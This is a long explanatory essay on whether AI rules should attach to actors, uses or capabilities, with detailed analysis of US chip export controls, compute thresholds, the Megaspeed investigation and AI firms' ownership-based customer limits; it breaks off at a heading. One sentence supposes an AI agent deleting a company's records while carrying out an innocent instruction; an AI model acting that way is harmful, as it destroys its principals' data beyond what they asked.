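# Regulating AI by Actor, Use or Capability, and What Each Approach Can Measure

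## Three things a rule can attach to: the actor, the use and the capability

Governments and companies that want to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) must decide what brings a person, company or system under their rules. An actor-based rule depends on who someone is, such as a buyer's nationality or owner, or the size of the firm that builds a model. A use-based rule depends on the purpose an AI system serves or the task someone gives it. A capability-based rule depends on what a model can do, which rule-makers either test directly or estimate from something easier to count. Most schemes mix the three, and much of the argument over AI regulation is about which should come first.

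A rule's trigger is the fact that brings someone under it, and its duty is what that person must then do. The trigger and the duty can concern different things. For example, the US Commerce Department keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose handling of American goods its inspectors could not check. Before selling to a listed company, an exporter must get a statement from it confirming what the goods are for, as Tongele, Johnson and colleagues explain in *EAR Part 744*, a set of slides by officials of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Here the trigger is the buyer's identity, while the duty concerns use. A legislature can change either without changing the other, which matters because complaints that a law is too burdensome are usually about its duties, while complaints that it covers the wrong people are about its triggers.

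"Actor" is an ambiguous word in this field. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists seven kinds of actor that lawmakers can target, including chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and end users. Users and developers matter most here, and lawmakers have different reasons for targeting each. Rules about users assume that some people are more likely than others to do harm, or to pass a tool to someone who will. Rules about developers assume that only companies with huge research budgets can build the models worth worrying about, whatever those companies intend. That is roughly why *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes should cover large developers. However, a developer's size is at best a rough indicator of what its models can do, and it doesn't indicate who will use them.

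### The same division in export control

Export-control officials have worked with this division for decades. When the Commerce Department proposed to reorganise its export rules, the Federal Register notice (1995) set aside one chapter for licences that depend on a list of goods and another for licences that depend on the "end-use or end-user". BIS's *Part 732*, the guide for exporters that followed in March 1996 and is still in force, sets out five questions. Four are "What is it?", "Where is it going?", "Who will receive it?" and "What will they do with it?", and the fifth covers other conduct, such as financing a weapons project. The end user is the party who finally receives the goods, and the end use is the purpose they put them to. The answer to "What is it?" is the item's place on the Commerce Control List, whose entries are based largely on technical parameters. A controlled item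 is therefore the nearest thing in export law to a capability-based trigger, since its classification depends on what it can do, whoever holds it. In 2018 Congress wrote the same division into Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which requires the Commerce Secretary to keep a list of controlled items and also a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security.

An exporter starts with the item and the destination. If those require no licence, the exporter must still consider the customer, because BIS's *Part 736* forbids anyone to knowingly send any item subject to the regulations to a prohibited end user or end use without a licence. Officials call this a catch-all control. For example, an office printer that is not on the control list needs a licence if the seller knows it is going to a plant that makes missiles for delivering nuclear weapons.

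The word "knowingly" matters a lot in that rule because a clerk can read an item's specifications off a data sheet but can't directly check the purpose of a buyer, who is often in another country. The catch-all therefore applies when the seller has "knowledge" of a bad use or when BIS has told the seller about one. BIS gives much of this notice through its Entity List, a published register of names and addresses. Checking whether a name is on the list is easier than judging a buyer's conduct. An early version, *BXA Facts Entities* (1997), issued when BIS was called the Bureau of Export Administration, listed nuclear and weapons institutes in China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. It also warned exporters that the list "is not comprehensive" and that they still had to find out who their customers were.

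### Expected harm, term by term

Which of these facts a rule-maker most needs depends on how harm comes about. For deliberate misuse, a simple product gives the yearly harm that an AI model adds:

*extra expected harm = people with access × chance that one of them attempts harm × uplift × damage per success*

Uplift is a person's chance of success with the model minus their chance without it. Researchers use similar formulas. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. It scales the result by how the developer releases the model, using 1 for a public service, less than 1 for vetted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due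 to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year. Both formulas also let AI increase the number of attempts, which the simple product treats as fixed.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a million people have access to a model and one in 100,000 of them tries to do serious harm in a given year, which makes ten attempts. The model raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 7%, an uplift of five percentage points, so it adds an expected half a success a year. If each success does $40 million of damage, the extra expected harm is $20 million a year. The table compares this baseline with three rules, whose effects are also invented.

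| Rule | People with access | Attempts a year | Uplift | Damage per success | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 points | $40 million | $20 million |
| Identity checks on users | 50,000 | 2 | 5 points | $40 million | $4 million |
| A ban on the harmful use, with prosecutions | 1,000,000 | 5 | 5 points | $40 million | $10 million |
| Safeguards required after a capability test | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 point | $40 million | $4 million |

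The identity checks cut access by a factor of 20 but harm by only a factor of five, because two of the ten attackers got through, perhaps on stolen documents. The chance that any given user is an attacker rose from one in 100,000 to one in 25,000. Counting only the closed accounts would overstate the reduction in harm by a factor of four.

An actor-based rule aimed at users affects the first two terms, the number of people with access and the chance that one of them means harm. A use-based rule also affects the chance of an attempt, through fear of punishment or refusal of service. It can affect damage too, because legislators can single out the settings where failure would do the most harm, as the EU does with its list of high-risk uses. Capability tests help estimate uplift, most directly through uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model. They also give some information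 about damage if a stronger model lets attackers reach better-defended targets. Rules for large developers affect uplift indirectly, and only to the extent that large developers build the most capable models.

Uplift is probably the easiest of the four to study in a laboratory. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the terms in one attack scenario. The experts differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than over probabilities of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 and a count has no upper limit. Still, expert opinion is least reliable on the terms that rules about users and uses are supposed to change. Across the nine scenarios the team modelled, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. Murray and colleagues conclude that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations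 Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a similar criticism of tests of hacking skill, because criminals adopt a tool partly according to how much money it saves them, which such tests don't measure.

The formula covers only misuse. If nobody attempts harm, the second term is zero, so the formula gives zero. But a bank's model can still wrongly turn down borrowers, and an AI agent can still delete a company's records while carrying out an innocent instruction.

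### What makes a trigger measurable

None of the four terms can be observed when somebody has to decide whether a rule applies, so rule-makers use proxies, which are easily measured quantities that stand in for ones that are hard to measure. The best-known proxy in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers can estimate the total before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP,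 about 17 times as much.

Any proxy produces false positives, catching things that pose little danger, and false negatives, missing things that are dangerous. A compute threshold, for example, could catch a harmless climate model that needs a lot of computation and miss a misinformation bot that needs little (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*).

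Fixed compute thresholds tend to miss more models over time because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways developers can also avoid a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and spending more compute at inference, when the model is answering. The last needs no extra training compute. Every compute threshold that *Beyond Training* surveys counts training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference.

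These are good reasons not to treat compute as the final measure of danger, but weaker reasons to stop using it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats it as an initial filter, and *Beyond Training* also keeps it as a pre-screen. A first filter can produce false positives if a closer test later clears them, but it must produce few false negatives, because nobody re-examines the models it misses. Ways around the threshold are therefore the more serious problem.

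Rules about users and uses also depend on proxies. BIS can put an address on the Entity List when goods sent there run a high risk of diversion. This produces a false positive when an honest company shares the address and a false negative when a smuggler moves to another one. Rules about uses usually rely on the customer's own account of what the product is for.

A proxy may also stop working because people respond to it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. Marilyn Strathern's familiar version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks. Wang and colleagues give an example from farming. EU law on genetically modified organisms targeted crops altered by one technique, recombinant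 DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and bred commercially useful crops that may be at least as risky as those the law covered.

None of this makes vague rules better. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a simulation of companies that adapt to regulation, rules that a firm can compute helped enforcement but also drew more conduct up to the limit of what they allowed. How fast conduct moves toward that limit presumably depends on how hard the measure is to fake. Misstating a purpose takes one sentence. Hiding a nationality by setting up a company in another country takes some money and a lawyer, and matching a frontier model with a fraction of the compute takes substantial engineering.

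### The case for regulating use

An alternative to technical measures that decay like this is to regulate what people do with the technology. Perault (2025) argues bluntly for this in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture-capital firm that invests in technology startups. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, Perault writes, the law holds the attacker to account, and legislators do not write a separate code for making hammers. Likewise, the protocols behind email and the web carried no regulatory burdens, and the law dealt with the people who misused them. Perault argues that because fraud is already illegal with or without AI, rules on how developers train models would not change a fraudster's liability. They would also cost startups more than large companies, which have more lawyers. Perault acknowledges that prosecutors may need training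 and money to bring cases involving AI fraud.

The firm has a financial interest in that conclusion. Wang and colleagues reach a similar one from a different starting point, and their argument is stronger. A system that scores loan applications has one use, so an evaluator knows what to test, which inputs to expect and how to repeat the result. A general-purpose model can screen tenants, write children's stories, draft contracts and debug code, and each use raises different concerns under a different body of law. These uses share only the underlying model, so a regulator who writes rules for the model can base them only on technical properties such as compute. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that a regulator relying on tests would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that nobody had built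 when the model passed.

The main reply starts from the same fact that a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so there is no use to classify when the developer puts it on the market. Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the case for regulating large developers, gave an example in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. OpenAI had just shown its GPT-4o model guessing a man's mood through a phone camera. The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, apart from medical and safety uses, but any user could ask the model to do it anywhere. Ball wondered whether that made ChatGPT unlawful in every European school, and whether that would make sense to anyone.

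Ball's remedy was to separate use from conduct. A use-based law lists things that people may not do with AI, while a conduct-based law forbids acts such as fraud or murder, whatever the means. Perault's hammer example fits conduct-based law. This approach avoids the GPT-4o problem because no one has to sort models by purpose, but regulators lose the chance to act early. Ball was answering Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had written that regulating by use often leads to "a far broader regulatory scope" than rules aimed at the technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Ball also quoted, had argued that this happens because whoever regulates use has to check on everyone's use of everything. One of the people Ball was criticising replied beneath the post that the GPT-4o example proved the critics' point, and that a law on conduct, though better, would still be broader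 than a compute threshold that covers only a few laboratories.

A lot therefore depends on whether courts can deal with the harm after it happens. For fraud they mostly can, because the damage is limited, someone can repay it, and the fear of prison deters some people from trying. For an engineered pandemic they cannot, and here Wang and colleagues depart from the hammer analogy. They would accept technical triggers on three conditions: that rules about uses and outcomes are impractical for the risk in question, that the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and that the benefits outweigh the harm the rule does. They cite nuclear safety, where governments control the materials and the plants before any accident happens. In the formula, punishment lowers the chance of an attempt, but if the damage term is large enough, even a small remaining chance is too much.

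### One request under each approach

Suppose someone pastes a few thousand lines of code into a chatbot and asks it to find a flaw that would let an outsider take control of the program.

Under an actor-based rule aimed at users, the provider checks the customer's account before it looks at the code. It may ask for the customer's name, country and employer, or whether the customer has registered as a security professional. A tester who works for a bank passes this check, and so does someone who has stolen the tester's password. A student with an anonymous account fails it, even if the code is the student's own homework.

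A use-based rule requires the provider to judge from a request what the answer will be used for. This is difficult because a security tester and an attacker send the same request. Both must first find the flaw, and their actions differ only afterwards, when the tester repairs it and the attacker uses it to break in. The provider can ask for proof that the customer has permission to test the software, or monitor what the customer requests next. Perault's version requires neither, and the law applies once someone has been harmed.

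For a capability-based rule, the request hardly matters, because the developer should have tested before release whether the model can find and exploit such flaws in well-defended software. Two published thresholds for this capability differ. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets its "High" level partly at "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which describes what the model can do. Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, refers to uplift that brings "additional expected harm at severe scale", which also depends on who is attacking and what they hit. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. The simplest safeguard for a model that crosses a threshold is to refuse everyone who asks for this kind of help, including the bank's tester. A developer that wants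 to keep the tester as a customer has to find out who is asking.

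## US export controls on AI chips

Chip makers face a similar difficulty, because the same processor can train a model for weapons research or help a shop recommend shoes. US officials first focused on the hardware. Since October 2022, BIS has required a licence to send the fastest AI chips to China, defining "fastest" by numbers on the manufacturer's data sheet. It later paid more attention to who owns the buyer and, in November 2026, to who rents time on computers built with the chips.

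### Speed limits and the chips built to fit them

The rule of October 7, 2022 covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, was then selling China the A100, which met both conditions. It responded with the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and Chinese companies could buy that without a licence. A year later BIS closed the gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the connection speed and relied on arithmetic speed, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

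*TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length*

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, which is why the formula contains a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit multiplications as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives the chip about the same score at either precision.

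For example, Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. BIS ignores sparsity, which halves the figure to 989.5 trillion. Nvidia counts each multiplication and addition separately, so its figure already includes the formula's factor of 2. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832.

The 2023 rule requires a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It sets lower limits for chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power from many small chips. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its size. The H20 also has more memory than the H100 and moves data in and out of it faster, which helps a great deal when running a finished model rather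 than training one. TPP doesn't measure the size or speed of a chip's memory. Goodhart's problem therefore appeared about a month after the rule, without Nvidia breaking any law.

In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20, using its power to tell a seller directly that a product needs one. The government reversed this decision that July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, whose TPP is more than six times the H20's. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory below a set speed. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, qualifies for this review, but the newer B200, at 36,000, does not.

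An auditor could check most of the conditions by counting. Under the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the seller's shipments to US customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia sold 600,000 H200s to American customers for domestic use, it could ship up to 300,000 to China and Macau. The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers to prevent remote access by prohibited parties, and that screening is much harder to audit.

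The November 2026 rule's summary lists no changes to this policy. US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to a headline in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). An approval permits shipment but does not show that the chips arrived, and Chinese regulators have at times told companies not to buy Nvidia's products.

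BIS also tried to widen its actor-based controls. The Entity List applies to companies by name, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued an "affiliates rule" that extended each listing to any company owned 50% or more by listed parties. On November 10, 2025, it suspended the rule for one year as part of a trade truce with China. The rule would then return unless the government extended the suspension. The chip controls depend on this rule less than controls on other exports do, because they have their own ownership test.

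### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration, was the most ambitious version of the controls. BIS extended the chip licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries by how far it trusted them. Companies in 18 close allies could buy freely, most other countries got a quota, and the arms-embargoed countries stayed shut out.

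The rule also added AI models to the Commerce Control List. Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 covered the unpublished weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS excluded any model less powerful than the best one with published weights, since a foreign buyer could download something better for free. This entry is the closest US export law has come to controlling models for what they can do, but its main trigger was training compute, and the comparison with published models would have required someone to decide what "less powerful" meant.

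Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a law firm's notice to clients, gives May 15, 2025 as the date by which companies had to comply with the rule. Days before that date, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule stayed on the books for another eighteen months.

The November 2026 rule formally removes most of it, including 4E091. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, identifies two parts that remain. These are a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, under which BIS claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. Without the foreign direct product rule, the controls would cover little, since Taiwanese factories make nearly all of Nvidia's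 best chips.

### Renting instead of buying

While BIS was arguing over which chips Chinese companies could buy, those companies could legally rent almost any of them. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That position made sense in 2009, when the worry was that a foreign user would keep a copy of the software. But a company training an AI model only needs to use the chips, and it can download the result. In August, Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that a US agency was mapping these rentals after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

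BIS issued the rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. (An executive order now has agencies call AI "super intelligence".) In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

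The central provision, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires an exporter to get a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it has "knowledge" that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined total processing performance of all the chips involved.

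The table converts that threshold into chips, using the 16-bit speeds that Nvidia publishes, without sparsity.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 5,068 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

Nvidia sells the B200 in servers of eight, so 42 servers exceed the threshold. For comparison, xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000 H100s.

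A total of 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second, whichever chips make it up. Training runs use perhaps 40% of the theoretical peak, which leaves 3 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, training the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, at 6 × 10^24 operations, would take about seven and a half months, and reaching 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. A Chinese company that stays under the limit could therefore train a fairly large model, but not one near the frontier. It could also serve many customers, since answering questions takes far less computing power than training.

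#### How the test works in practice

Part 772 of the export regulations defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Officials may infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards what it knows or wilfully avoids finding out. A seller that never asks a data centre about its tenants therefore can't safely plead ignorance if the circumstances were suspicious. A seller that asked and had no reason to doubt the false answer it got is in a much better position. The rule also requires data centres, foundries and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their indirect ownership.

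Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve European customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Singapore firm whose parent is in Hangzhou. The rental comes to 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence, even though the chips stay where they are and the original seller did nothing wrong. Morrison Foerster explain that this duty applies to whoever holds the chips, whether or not they took part in the first sale.

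If the operator offered only 700 chips, the total would be 11.1 million and it would need no licence for the rental. If it offered another 700 from a building in Thailand, the total would rise to 22.2 million only if the two sites were "linked data centers", meaning facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Otherwise, each site would count alone. A company can't easily train one large model across unconnected sites, but it can answer chatbot queries from them without much trouble, so the rule constrains training more tightly than everyday use.

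A data centre that was already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule's one exception for purpose lets companies rent chips without a licence for commercial recommender systems, which pick the next video or product to show someone. EconoTimes adds that this exception comes with reporting and due-diligence conditions.

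BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants are, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It excludes chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter reports on them (monthly, according to Stan). An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence. The exclusion applies only to this country-based requirement, so the data-centre provision still applies if the American company rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer.

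The same rule tightens checks at the factory. A foundry that receives a chip design can't always tell what the chip is for, so BIS tells it to presume that certain advanced designs are controlled data-centre chips. Foundries and packaging companies could overcome that presumption in several ways, but the rule now allows fewer of them when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country to which exports of such chips need a licence.

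BIS calls the data-centre provision an end-use control, but most of what decides a case is the tenant's identity and the number of chips.

| Part of the rule | What it tests | Where the exporter finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip is on the control list | Hardware, as a proxy for capability | Data sheet |
| Tenant or its ultimate parent has headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country | Actor (user) | Company registers, ownership documents |
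| Data centre supplies computing power to that tenant | Use of the chips | Contracts, questions to the operator |
| More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Amount of hardware | Chip counts, network plans |
| Destination is one of the five added countries | Place | Shipping documents |
| Buyer has a US headquarters or parent | Actor (user) | Company registers |
| Chips run only a commercial recommender system | Use of the computation | The tenant's own account |

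The recommender exception is the only part that depends on what the chips compute, and it is the hardest to check from outside. ByteDance, for instance, runs both TikTok's recommendations and a popular chatbot, and both can run on the same chips.

### How many chips have reached China

The best-known recent estimate of how many restricted Nvidia chips have reached China comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), dated November 12, puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts. The figure comes from the firm's commercial model, which tracks where AI chips are made and where they go, and excludes chips such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules.

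Three weeks later, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) published some of the evidence in *No Red Flags*. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product first. A Taiwanese server that stops in Malaysia on its way to China therefore appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. The firm thinks many are AI machines because the trade through Malaysia and Indonesia averages 350,000 to 450,000 a unit, far too much for an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

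That is good evidence of a large trade, but it supports only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. $11 billion buys 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts and the B200 version at 14.3, so the servers would draw between 0.28 and 0.39 gigawatts, around a fifth to a quarter of the total. The rest depends on private data and on other routes and years. Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

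Gigawatts are also an odd unit for a controlled item, because the same number of gigawatts can mean quite different amounts of computing power, depending on which chips the smugglers chose. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* (2026) converted the estimate to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which works if each uses one kilowatt. By Nvidia's server ratings, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s or 840,000 B200s, and the B200s would have about 60% more TPP in total.

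Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made an earlier estimate in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They concluded that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Their figure covers a single year, so it doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis's. The width of the range is probably the more useful finding, since the top is more than ten times the bottom even though each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

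### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, shows that officials can know a lot about a buyer without knowing where its chips went. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) took the unusual step of describing an open investigation in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce opened a case in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

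Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), a digest of press reports. The records did not show that the hardware reached China, and the company denies wrongdoing. The attorney general said prosecutors found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that police in Singapore found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and that investigations continue.

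Two governments had the sales records and visited the premises, but more than a year later neither had announced a charge against Megaspeed. An inspector can count the machines in a hall and compare serial numbers with invoices, but those checks don't show who was logged into the machines. If Megaspeed was renting Chinese companies access to chips outside China, BIS's position since 2009 suggests that the rental itself was lawful at the time. Morrison Foerster warns, however, that the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of such past arrangements. Democrats on two House committees have asked Commerce whether anyone halted its inquiry, though the joint statement contains no allegation of misconduct by officials.

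Prosecutors have had more success where someone physically moved chips. They have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to the joint statement. That number depends on how many cases the authorities found and chose to bring, so it can't show whether smuggling is rising or falling.

### The argument over the controls

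The government argues that advanced AI requires computing power and that the United States can withhold it. BIS says it fears AI will be used for better weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. Chips suit export controls better than most dual-use goods because they are physical objects, only a few companies make them, and anyone trying to develop frontier AI needs tens of thousands of them. If China can't make enough of its own, withholding chips leaves fewer for both military laboratories and chatbot companies. This shows a drawback of the actor-based rule, which treats every company with a Chinese parent as a possible supplier to the military. The recommender exception makes the rule slightly more precise.

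Supporters of tighter controls saw the rental gap as the obvious failure, because restricting chip shipments to a company does little if it can use the same chips over the internet. Patel and colleagues, who favour some restrictions, expected Congress to go further through the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, but warned that poorly designed rules would damage American interests.

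Industry's main complaint is lost business, and the early effects of the November rule went well beyond what its text requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that some sellers now refuse chips to smaller cloud companies that rent *any* capacity to Chinese firms, although the rule permits up to 12,000,000 TPP without a licence. Nanos and colleagues collect reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of that firm's work, says the firm counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of this caution may fade as BIS grants licences. But a broad definition of "knowledge" gives sellers a reason to avoid all doubtful customers,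 including honest ones, who are the rule's false positives.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has for years made a different objection, that the controls shut American companies out of the Chinese market and gave Chinese rivals such as Huawei both the customers and the motive to catch up. Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake, but his argument about incentives is reasonable, and no one can settle it by counting exports. Beijing calls the new rule "economic coercion", EconoTimes reports.

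Supporters and opponents of the controls disagree partly about when advanced AI will matter most. If it matters most in the next two or three years, slowing China now may be worthwhile even if it strengthens Huawei later. If the contest lasts decades, there is more reason to worry about a rival chip industry. In November 2026, a group of US senators cited estimates that China's best AI was six to nine months behind America's. Supporters can credit the controls with that gap, while opponents can point out that it is only months after four years of controls. The gap is weaker evidence than either side suggests, because neither can observe how far behind China would be without the controls.

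### What an exporter or an inspector can count

The Bureau of Industry and Security can calculate a chip's total processing performance exactly. It can also count licences, declared shipments and, during an inspection, the machines in a building. It can measure ownership as long as the documents are accurate. A company can also openly move its headquarters, as the Chinese-founded AI startup Manus did in 2025 when it relocated to Singapore. An exporter then has to find out who owns or controls the company, and no register will list a founder who holds shares through a friend.

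The number of chips that reach China can only be estimated, and it is even harder to determine what they compute. A data-centre operator can see how much power a tenant uses and how heavily the tenant's machines communicate, which may distinguish training from answering queries. But the operator can't tell a medical model from a military one without looking at the tenant's data.

Chinese companies can also gain capability without an export licence. They can write more efficient algorithms, buy Chinese chips or learn from the outputs of American models. A sale of chips within the United States is not an export, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres there and use them from abroad.

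## How AI companies decide who may use their models

Learning from an American model's outputs takes little more than an account, and the company that runs the model decides who gets an account. AI companies refuse some customers because of where they are or who owns them. They also limit access to the models that are best at hacking to people whose identity and work they have checked.

### Countries and owners

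Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not sell access to them in China. Until September 2025, a Chinese company could still sign up through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) ended this by excluding any organisation controlled, through its ownership, from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever the organisation operates. That includes organisations "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly," by companies with headquarters in such countries. Anthropic's main reason was that the law there can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes this as the first time a major US AI firm had publicly blocked customers over foreign ownership, and estimates the revenue at stake in the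 hundreds of millions.

Anthropic's rule resembles BIS's suspended affiliates rule, but BIS's applies at 50% ownership, while Anthropic's numerical test applies only above 50%. Suppose a Chinese company on the Entity List and a German company each own half of a joint venture. The venture would meet BIS's test but not Anthropic's numerical one. Anthropic could still exclude it under its broader wording about control, which sets no percentage.

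The rule is less clear for longer chains of ownership. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the customer, it controls both, but its share of the customer's profits is 36%. The announcement doesn't specify which figure counts. The numerical test also counts only stakes held by companies, so a startup whose Chinese founders own it personally would pass. A startup that moved its headquarters out of China, as Manus did, would pass too. But a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner would lose access to Claude, even for payroll work.

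### Twenty-four thousand false accounts

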